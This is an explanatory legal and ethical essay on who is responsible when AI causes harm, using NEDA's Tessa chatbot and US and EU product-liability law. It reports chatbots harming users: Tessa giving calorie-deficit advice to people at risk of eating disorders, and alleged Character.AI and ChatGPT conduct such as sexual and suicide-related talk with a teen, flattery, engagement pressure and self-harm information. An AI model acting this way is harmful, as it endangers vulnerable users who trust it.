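# Allocating responsibility for AI harm among vendors, deployers and researchers

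## What happened with the Tessa chatbot, and what could "responsible" mean?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system hurts someone, deciding who must answer for the harm, and who must pay, is a question of both law and moral philosophy. The question is harder when several organisations made the system together, as can happen in health care. Academics (the researchers) design and test a program, a company (the vendor) supplies the software and usually runs it, and a charity or hospital (the deployer) offers it to the public. If the program then causes harm, each can truthfully point to something the others did.

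Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, involved a vendor, a deployer and researchers. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, offered Tessa on its website from February 2022 and withdrew it on 30 May 2023, after it had told people how to cut calories and lose weight. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities had designed it, and Cass, a San Francisco company formerly named X2AI, ran it. Much of the later dispute was about the difference between a rule-based chatbot, which can only give replies that someone wrote in advance, and a generative model, which composes new replies that nobody has approved. The researchers built Tessa as a rule-based chatbot. According to Cass, it also had a generative feature by the time it gave the dieting advice.

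### From a scripted course to dieting advice

The project began in 2018, when NEDA funded Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, to look for ways technology could reach people who never get treatment, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Her team turned an older online prevention programme into Body Positive, a course of eight scripted conversations that Tessa delivered to women at risk of an eating disorder.

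Control over Tessa was already split in the trial version, which Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. The researchers wrote the conversations and could edit them without X2AI's help. But the scripts ran on X2AI's platform, which added a crisis module, a function that recognised and responded to users' questions, and a proprietary algorithm that classified users' messages as positive, negative or unsure. The algorithm helped to select a suitable prewritten reply but did not write any text. When a user asked something outside the script, Tessa gave a stock reply saying that it had no good answer.

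NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, after a clinical trial with encouraging results. The chatbot was for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for those NEDA deemed to have one already. Cass administered the software from the start, and NEDA paid nothing for the service, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023).

Later that year Cass changed the software. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder and chief executive, called the change a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used a generative model. Tessa could now compose answers to questions it would previously have turned away. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. Neither outlet reports whose model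 Cass used, so there may be a fourth party, an upstream developer whose model Cass built into its own system.

The first known complaint dates from October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorders association in Massachusetts, had screenshots of Tessa urging her to replace "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips" with healthy snacks such as fruit. Ostroff saw this as diet culture, which the course should have worked against. NEDA passed the screenshots on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says that a similar event followed in early 2023, when NEDA notified Cass of an answer outside its guidelines, this time involving the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says she does not know what event he means.

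Meanwhile, NEDA was preparing to close its telephone and online helpline, which had run for more than twenty years and had served nearly 70,000 people in the previous year. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections, counted the helpline staff's votes on 17 March 2023 (four for the union, none against) and certified the union on 27 March, according to its docket *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023). On 31 March the chair of NEDA's board told the staff that the helpline would wind down, "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". NEDA denied any link with the union, citing a surge in crisis calls, waits of 6 to 11 days for a reply, and growing legal exposure from relying on volunteers. Thompson later said that two separate decisions had become conflated, and that NEDA had never meant to suggest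 Tessa could offer the human connection of the helpline. Even so, the announcement bears on responsibility because it made people who were already ill more likely to end up talking to a tool meant for people who were only at risk.

National Public Radio reported the closure on 24 May. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer included resources on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell published her account on Instagram on Monday 29 May. NEDA's head of communications called it "a flat out lie" in a comment, then deleted the comment after seeing the screenshots, according to the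 Daily Dot, as relayed in Business Insider's *Eating disorder helpline that reportedly planned to fire its human staff* (2023). Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa and got the same weight-loss target. NEDA took Tessa down the next day.

Thompson said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) that Cass had counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over that holiday weekend. That is one in a thousand, but the figure is the vendor's own, and it is not very informative because most messages in a conversation give no occasion for dieting advice. The share of questions about weight that drew a bad answer would be more useful, but neither Cass nor NEDA seems to have given it.

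It is also unclear whether anybody was hurt. The people known to have received the advice were testing the chatbot. KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* reports them saying that such replies would have derailed their recovery or could have been deadly. NEDA said 5,289 people had used the chatbot since February 2022, but none of the coverage describes an attempt to find out how they fared.

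### The explanations change

NEDA and Cass first blamed outsiders. Rauws told HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) that traffic had risen by 600% and that some of it came from "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". He also apologised and thanked those who had tested it out of concern. Thompson said in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* that Cass was to run the course with "zero opportunity for generative programming". She quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how a closed system had let such content through. When a Wall Street Journal reporter asked whether Cass had added AI to the chatbot, Rauws said that some of the company's chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them. The following week he told the newspaper that the 2022 upgrade had included Tessa.

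The vendor's later account is more believable because it was awkward to admit and fits the evidence better than trickery does. Maxwell had opened with a plain question about how Tessa helped people. Fitzsimmons-Craft read the exchange in much the same way, telling Scripps News that it was either a bug or a feature that someone had turned on.

| | Researchers | Cass (vendor) | NEDA (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
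| Did | Wrote and tested the scripted course | Supplied the platform, ran Tessa, added generated answers in 2022 | Funded the project, offered Tessa to the public, announced a move from the helpline to Tessa, withdrew it |
| Knew | That their version gave only prewritten replies; nothing suggests they knew of the upgrade | Of the upgrade, of the snack complaint and, by its own account, of another bad answer in early 2023 | Of the snack complaint; denies knowing of the upgrade |
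| Controlled | The scripts during the trial; Fitzsimmons-Craft had no part in the 2023 version | The software, its updates and the means to review messages | Whether to offer Tessa, to whom, and when to stop |
| Later said | That they did not write the snack advice, and that their design could not improvise | First that bad actors had tried to trick Tessa, then that the contract covered the upgrade; apologised | That nobody consulted it and it would have refused; apologised |

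### What remains in dispute

Rauws says the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson says NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both statements could be true, because the contract may have given Cass a general right to improve its product, and Cass may have made these changes without telling NEDA. None of the reports quotes the contract, so what it permitted is unknown.

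The evidence leans towards NEDA on whether Cass told it about the generative feature, but does not settle the question. Nobody has produced a message in which Cass announced the feature. If Rauws is right about early 2023, NEDA had seen at least one answer outside its guidelines. That might have led NEDA to ask where the answer came from, but it would not have amounted to being told. The chair's phrase "AI-assisted technology" also proves little, since it could equally describe the old tone-judging algorithm. NEDA's account is weaker on earlier warnings. Thompson told Business Insider that NEDA had seen none of "the kinds of messages or issues" that Maxwell reported with any previous user. That may be accurate as worded, since snack advice is milder than a calorie deficit and Ostroff was a fellow professional, but it omits a warning that NEDA had itself handled seven months earlier.

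It is also unclear who wrote the snack advice. Rauws says it was part of Tessa's "pre-scripted language" and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not design Tessa to offer it. These statements could both be true if the text came from elsewhere on the vendor's platform. The company's main chatbot, Tess, had similar material. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions a version that a health system had customised to support weight-management goals among adolescents with symptoms of prediabetes, and *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* lists a module named "Depression diet" with eating tips. No one has shown that either was used in Tessa. Alternatively, somebody may have altered the course's own session on healthy eating after the trial. The timing does not settle the question, because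 Cass has said only that the upgrade came in 2022, which could mean before or after October.

Later writers disagree about what kind of system Tessa was. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, treat it as a scripted program throughout and attribute the bad advice to unvetted changes in its content, including changes by the vendor. That is hard to reconcile with what Rauws admitted in June 2023. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue instead that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it contained the tone-judging algorithm and sometimes replied inappropriately. Their example is Tessa praising a user who had just written that she hated her appearance. But that praise was a standard prewritten reply, and Chan and colleagues list the algorithm among the remedies for such replies. An algorithm that selects among prewritten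 lines can choose a bad one, but it cannot invent a calorie target. Sharp and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that results from one version of a chatbot may not hold after an upgrade.

No official finding in the public record resolves any of this. In a statement quoted in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA promised "a complete investigation". Thompson later confirmed to Scripps News that NEDA had found an underlying issue but did not specify it, and no report of the investigation appears to have been published. The legal proceedings on record concern employment. The NLRB's docket *NEDA* (2023) contains a charge that the union filed on 3 April over layoffs and bargaining, and a second NLRB docket, also titled *NEDA* (2023), contains an individual's charge over discipline from May. The board approved the withdrawal of both on 31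 May, the day after Tessa went offline. Press coverage from 2023 mentions no lawsuit or regulator's action over the dieting advice itself, and neither do Reddy and Reddy two years later, though a claim may still have been settled quietly or drawn no attention. The available account therefore relies on what the parties told journalists, and each party had a reputation to protect.

### Five things that "responsible" can mean

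Thompson and Rauws rejected different kinds of responsibility when Thompson said "we did not authorize that" and Rauws said that Cass had kept to its contract. The word "responsible" has at least five senses that matter for Tessa, and a party can be responsible in one sense but not another.

The weakest sense of "responsible" is causal. If Rauws's account is right, Cass's upgrade caused the calorie advice, because Tessa could not have composed those sentences without it. NEDA's decision to put Tessa on its website was also a cause, as was the researchers' decision to build a chatbot. Nearly everyone involved with the system is responsible in this sense, including people who did nothing wrong.

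Blame depends not only on who caused the harm but also on what each party knew or should have found out, and what it could have done instead. If Cass switched on generated answers for an audience prone to eating disorders and told nobody at NEDA, Cass is to blame for not telling them, and NEDA is to blame only for any questions it should have asked after the October complaint but didn't. If Cass sent a clear notice that nobody at NEDA read, NEDA bears more of the blame, even though the harm was caused in the same way.

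Someone can also be responsible in the sense of owing an explanation, whether or not they are at fault. NEDA openly took on this responsibility when it promised a complete investigation to the people who used its services, and it would have owed them an explanation even if every fault had been Cass's. Saying that there was an underlying issue without saying what it was does very little to meet that obligation.

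Responsibility can also mean a duty to prevent harm before it happens. After the upgrade, someone needed to read what Tessa was telling people. Cass was able to, since it later went through a weekend's messages and counted the bad ones. NEDA had the guidelines to judge them by. The published accounts do not say which of the two was supposed to check routinely, and neither may have been. That would not excuse either of them, because parties who set up a risky service together can be at fault for leaving this duty unassigned.

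The last sense is liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm. Suppose a user followed the advice to run a 1,000-calorie deficit, relapsed, and needed hospital treatment. If a court ordered Cass to pay her bills, Cass would be liable, whether or not anyone thought worse of the company. A party may also deserve blame but owe nothing, because no one suffered an injury that the law compensates. Rauws's reply is limited here because a contract between Cass and NEDA may settle what they owe each other, but it does not ordinarily decide what either owes to a user who never signed it.

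The two main grounds for liability are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable organisation would have done, and harmed them as a result. Under the strict form of product liability, the law on harm from defective products, they must show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, even if the maker was careful. If Cass had tested its new feature as thoroughly as any sensible company would and a dangerous reply had still slipped through, a negligence claim would probably fail, but a strict liability claim might succeed. Claimants can initially allege both. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and her amended complaint of July 2025 alleges strict liability and negligence,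 each for defective design and for failure to warn, according to The National Law Review. In Tessa's case, a negligence claim would depend almost entirely on the disputed facts of who knew about the upgrade and what they did about it. Those facts would matter much less under strict liability, where the main questions would be whether a chatbot is a product at all and whether Tessa was defective.

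## Is a chatbot that gives harmful advice a defective product?

Strict liability applies to products, but usually not to services, such as an appointment with a dietitian, or to information, such as the contents of a diet book. Anyone harmed by a service or information must normally prove negligence. A chatbot resembles all three, because a company builds and distributes it as software, it answers one person at a time as an adviser would, and its output is text. For someone who relapsed after following Tessa's advice, this classification could decide whether her claim depended on the dispute over who knew about the 2022 upgrade.

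The law has reasons for treating products differently from professional services and publications. A manufacturer chooses the design, can test it before sale, and can spread the cost of occasional injuries across its customers. Someone who sells expertise promises reasonable care, so a doctor who treats a patient competently is not liable just because the patient gets worse. The law also protects books and newspapers, because publishers would publish less if they had to pay for every error, however careful they had been.

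### Mushrooms and flight charts

American courts mostly start from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law, and they bind nobody until a court adopts them. Under section 402A, a business that sells a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition must pay for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took all possible care and the victim never bought anything from it. The section does not define "product", and its examples are things like cars, water heaters and chairs. The later Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also covers other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way, but it excludes services.

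Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, show how hard it is to fit information into this scheme. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from an airliner crash near Las Vegas in 1964. Jeppesen used government data to make landing charts for pilots. The words and numbers on its Las Vegas chart were correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, seemed to share a scale when one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The court accepted that the chart was a defective product. Pilots already had access to the data, and Jeppesen was selling them a picture of it that they could take in at a glance.

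In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe, ate some, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply strict liability. The judges reasoned that the printed book was a product but the ideas in it were not. They compared a flight chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check its authors' facts.

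The compass comparison overstates the distinction, since the mushroom hunters relied on their guide just as practically as the pilots relied on their charts. The better explanation may be that a pilot reads an altitude off a chart and flies it, whereas a reader is supposed to weigh what an author says. Tessa's advice has features of both. A daily calorie limit is a number to act on, but it came in ordinary sentences that a magazine might print. The judges in *Winter* also remarked in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be treated like a chart. That helps a claimant a little, though in 1991 they were presumably thinking of programs that do calculations, where errors are plain.

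### What the *Garcia* ruling decided

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users talk to artificial characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product liability claims against the two companies. She did not find that the app was defective, because a judge at that stage takes the claimant's allegations as true and asks only whether they could support a claim.

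Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway found the earlier cases divided. Courts had declined to apply strict liability to the ideas in a violent video game and in the game books of Dungeons & Dragons. They had split on social media. A California state court thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed claims about particular functions of several platforms. Florida had a closer precedent in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), where a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial court called the app a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not any idea expressed in it.

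Conway sorted Garcia's allegations along the same line. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters with human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She wrote that even if the conversations were what finally harmed Sewell, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A claimant can therefore bring a product claim over harm from a chatbot's words if she can trace those words to a design choice.

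This distinction is hard to maintain. Conway treated the characters' human mannerisms as design, but those mannerisms consist of text, such as typing "Uhm" and insisting that they are real people. And if harmful words count as a design matter whenever a design choice made them possible, so does almost everything a generative model produces, because someone chose its training and its filters. By the same logic, the mushroom guide would have been a product, since its errors reached readers only because the publisher had no system for catching them.

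One reply is that the mushroom guide had authors who meant what they wrote. Nobody at Character Technologies wrote or approved the characters' sentences, so strict liability would not make a writer afraid to share an idea. Conway did not make this argument, but it fits her treatment of free speech. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. If a later court decides that they do, much of the product claim could fail.

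Conway also did not decide whether any feature was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The two companies also agreed in principle to settle suits by other families, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. No appeals court reviewed the order, and a trial judge's reasoning does not bind other courts. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* therefore overstates the ruling's effect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) more accurately describes the ruling as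 extending to a chatbot the attention to function and design that courts had developed for social media.

### The ChatGPT cases

The suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT may provide an answer that carries more weight. In November 2025 lawyers asked the California courts to manage eight of these suits together. Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the request on 3 February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026; JCCP 5431), and by then the group had grown to twelve. Claimants now closely follow the line between design and content. In their petition, the lawyers blame a memory that stores intimate personal details, mannerisms that imitate empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users, pressure to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. In one suit, which has a parallel with Tessa, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused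 their son's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to a new model, GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

Some of the allegations are harder to treat as claims about design. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs also say ChatGPT gave people information about how to harm themselves. OpenAI can compare that information with the mushroom guide.

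Despite its name, the proceeding has not established that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI could be expected to argue that it is not when challenging the complaints, but Murphy's order put such challenges on hold until a judge took over the coordinated cases. The reported steps since then have been organisational. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October a legal advocacy group and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which the group expects to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

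OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but he decided only that the suit need not wait for the related state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

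Claimants can sometimes win without a court treating the technology as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat such features as products, and says the courts are still deciding whether to do so. Eight state attorneys general took another route when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix describe their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, a charge that can apply to a service as well as a product. But a negligence claim requires an injured person to prove carelessness, and a deception claim requires a misleading statement as well as a dangerous chatbot.

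### What would make Tessa defective in American law

A claimant who persuades a court that a chatbot is a product must still show a defect, and the Restatement (Third) recognises three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect affects every unit because the design itself is unsafe. The third kind is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings, and any disclaimers on Tessa's answers would be relevant to it.

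The category of manufacturing defects fits software badly, since every copy is normally the same. A claimant could argue that Tessa departed from its intended design, because NEDA had expected a closed course with no generated answers. But according to Rauws, Cass added the question-and-answer feature deliberately. If the feature worked as built, a dangerous answer from it suggests a design defect.

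Courts judge designs by two main tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, which grew out of section 402A, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the danger of the design against its benefits. The Restatement (Third) version requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. States differ over which test to use. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to make claimants prove an alternative design. California allows either test. Under its risk-utility test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. California also limits the consumer-expectation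 test to products that people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI or Cass could argue that a language model is too complex for that.

Tessa does badly on both tests. Even a user who knows nothing about language models would expect a chatbot on an eating-disorder charity's website not to recommend a calorie deficit. The alternative design is also unusually easy to identify, because until the upgrade Tessa gave a stock reply to any question outside the script. Going back to that reply would have made Tessa somewhat less useful. Cass could also point to the low rate of unhealthy messages in its own count, but a low rate is less reassuring when the users are at risk of an illness that dieting can bring on.

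The harder issue is whether a complaint about the calorie advice concerns Tessa's design or the information it gave. Tessa gave Maxwell a calorie deficit and a weekly weight-loss goal of the sort that health agencies have long given to overweight adults. This advice was not false in the way the mushroom guide was, but it was dangerous because of who was asking, and where. The fault was that the system gave ordinary weight-loss advice to people it was supposed to protect from dieting, which is much closer to a flaw in how an app works than to an error in a book. On Conway's reasoning, a claim that Cass should never have let Tessa improvise about weight for this audience would probably survive a motion to dismiss. A court that followed *Winter* more strictly could still dismiss the claim, on the ground that the user took in words and acted on them.

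If Rauws is right that the snack advice of October 2022 was prewritten, it is a weaker basis for a product claim, because a person composed it and it looks more like a line in a diet book. A rule-based chatbot may therefore be less exposed to strict liability than a generative model that gives the same advice. A claimant might avoid that result by challenging how the program matched replies to users, but she would need evidence of a fault in the matching as well as in the text.

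A user suing under Section 402A would also need to show physical harm. One who needed hospital treatment after restricting her food could meet that requirement, but distress alone often would not, because American courts limit claims for purely emotional harm in ways that vary by state.

### The European rules and the horseradish case

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) partly answers this question by classing software as a product. Recital 13, in its preamble, includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet without installing it, so calling a chatbot an online service would not stop it from counting as a product. Under the same recital, however, information is not a product, and the rules should not cover the content of digital files such as e-books.

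The directive could not have applied to Tessa, which NEDA withdrew in May 2023. It covers only products that reach the European market after 8 December 2026, and NEDA was an American charity with an American audience. The earlier directive, from 1985, did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered programs supplied online. A more useful comparison is a hypothetical case in which a company launches the same chatbot in Austria in 2027 and a user relapses after following the same generated answers.

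The hardest precedent for a user harmed by a chatbot's advice comes from Austria. In December 2016 a regional edition of the *Kronen Zeitung*, a mass-market newspaper, ran a herbal health column that recommended a poultice of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A subscriber kept the poultice on for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction, and sued the publisher, Krone-Verlag. Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the newspaper was a defective product under the 1985 Product Liability Directive.

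The Court of Justice held in *KRONE* (2021) that a bad health tip did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. The court reasoned that a defect has to lie in the product itself, including its presentation and use. The tip was a service carried by the newspaper and had no bearing on the newspaper as a physical object. If bad advice could make a newspaper defective, the distinction between products and services would disappear. The publisher or columnist might still be liable under other rules, such as those on negligence.

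A vendor would argue that its chatbot is like the newspaper, with the software as the medium and the dieting advice as the information. This argument ought to succeed for a newspaper's health column published in an app, because the app only displays what a columnist wrote. It is less convincing for generated answers. Unlike paper, a generative chatbot is designed to compose the words it delivers, so a dangerous answer comes from the product's own operation. Recital 13 supports this reading because it refers to software causing damage through its execution. Its examples of excluded information are also finished works stored in files, whereas Tessa generated its calorie target only when Maxwell asked.

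On balance, a European court should find that the calorie advice came from a product. This is uncertain because no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot, and a vendor could show that its system mostly repeated published guidance. Rauws said that Tessa's feature drew only on authoritative sources. As in America, the prewritten snack advice would be harder to separate from the contents of an e-book.

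If *KRONE* did not bar the claim, the user could prove a defect fairly easily. Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several on the directive's list fit Tessa closely: the needs of the particular group the product is for, the effect of any ability to acquire new features after launch, and, for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. A chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders has arguably failed in that purpose if it encourages dieting. The earlier, safer version of Tessa would carry less weight than in a risk-utility test, because the existence of a better product does not by itself make another one defective.

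The European rules on injury also suit this kind of case better. They allow compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health, which the preamble describes as certified harm that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. A diagnosed relapse into anorexia should qualify even before it causes lasting physical damage, but being upset by the chatbot's answer would not.

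Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but presumptions that the defendant may rebut lighten this burden. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The disclosure presumption could matter most to our Austrian user, since the vendor would hold the message logs and the software's history. It is doubtful that fluent but dangerous advice counts as an "obvious malfunction", because the preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, and a chatbot recommending a harmful diet shows no such visible failure.

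If she proved the defect, the court would presume that it caused her illness, provided the illness was of a kind typically consistent with that defect, as a relapse after advice to cut calories plausibly is. If technical complexity made the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, she would need to show only that it was likely. She would then not have to explain why the model wrote a particular sentence. The vendor could answer that eating disorders often recur without a chatbot's involvement, and point to earlier episodes or other triggers in her medical history. It could also rely on *KRONE*. The presumptions would not help her there, because they cover defects and causation, and whether the advice is part of the product is a question of law.

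## Which of the parties counts as the maker?

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a defective product, it still has to decide who made it. Cass is the obvious maker of Tessa, but NEDA, the researchers and any company that supplied the language model also helped make it. American and European law can each treat several of these parties as makers of the same product. An injured user can then sue any of them, and how they would share the cost is a separate question.

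### Suppliers of parts

In the United States, section 5 of the Restatement (Third) sets out when the supplier of a part is liable for harm that the finished product causes. The supplier is liable if the part was defective in itself and the defect caused the harm. Even if the part was not defective, the supplier can be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and this defect caused the harm.

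The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) arose from an accident at Sharp's microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu had supplied the metal presses, each with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. Another company had drawn up the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout placed a robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. When McArthur Davis reached in to clear scrap, a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed Davis's hand. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, finding that the press was not unreasonably dangerous when it left the company's factory. On appeal, the federal judges asked the Tennessee court whether state law limited the liability of parts suppliers in this way. The Tennessee court held that it did, and adopted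 section 5.

The limit exists mainly because suppliers would otherwise have to hire experts in every customer's trade to check machines they had no role in designing. Under the official comments on section 5, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specially for the product, helps alter the product to accept the part, or plays a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the customer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical service or advice by itself.

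Like Komatsu's press, a general-purpose language model can be safe on its own but dangerous where someone else installs it. If Cass licensed a model that gives reasonable weight-loss advice to most people who ask, the danger came from offering it to people at risk of an eating disorder. The upstream developer would then be liable only if it had helped Cass design the feature.

### Selling under one's own name

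Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third), a business that distributes someone else's product as its own has the same liability as the manufacturer. The rule dates from a time when shops seldom had to pay for faults in goods they merely sold, and courts made an exception for shops that put their own label on the goods. It matters less now that section 402A makes commercial sellers strictly liable anyway. It can still apply to an organisation that did little of the technical work but whose name persuaded people to use the product.

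A company does not usually count as a product's maker just because the product carries its name. In the Supreme Court of Nevada's *Hernandez v. The Home Depot, Inc*, Oscar Hernandez alleged that a nail gun fell to the ground and shot a nail into his chest. The tool carried the RIDGID brand, which Ridge Tool Company had licensed to Home Depot, but other companies had designed and built it. The court held that Ridge Tool was not strictly liable, because a company that only licenses its trademark can do little to make the product safer. A trademark owner could be strictly liable if it took a substantial part in design, manufacture or distribution. Two judges dissented, arguing that a trusted name helps sell a dangerous product, and that the name's owner, who profits from those sales, should have a reason to check what it endorses.

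NEDA gave visitors access to Tessa on its own website, so it did more than lend its name. Whether it offered Tessa "as its own" depends on what visitors saw. Naming Cass somewhere on the page might not have protected NEDA, judging by the Supreme Court of Washington's decision in *Rublee v. Carrier Corporation*. That case concerned asbestos cement made by Quigley, a subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer. The bags identified Quigley as the manufacturer and Pfizer as its parent, and some advertising showed the two logos side by side above the words "Manufacturers of Refractories". The court sent the case back for trial because a reasonable consumer could have believed that Pfizer was also a manufacturer.

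The Washington court was applying an older version of the rule, section 400 of the Restatement (Second), which fits Tessa fairly well. It covers products supplied as a gift or loan, so it would not matter that Tessa was free. It also applies where users take the supplier's reputation as an assurance of quality, as many people probably do with an eating-disorder charity's website. Section 14 is narrower in one respect, because it covers only those "engaged in the business" of selling or distributing products, and NEDA could argue that a charity offering a free prevention course is not in that business.

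### Google's part in Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway allowed Megan Garcia to sue Google as the maker of a component of the Character.AI app, although Google neither made nor distributed the app itself. According to Garcia's complaint, the founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged the two engineers to keep developing the technology. They started work on their own company while still at Google and left that November. Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app.

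In May 2023 Google also began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders. That deal may show how close the companies were, but it came after Sewell Setzer's death and so cannot have contributed to it.

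Conway did not accept that publishing an idea makes a company a supplier. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, then Google had supplied no part. But Garcia's allegation that Google contributed intellectual property and technology went further than that. Conway treated Google's provision of cloud services as participation in the integration. Garcia alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without those services. The alleged defect was the model's human manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

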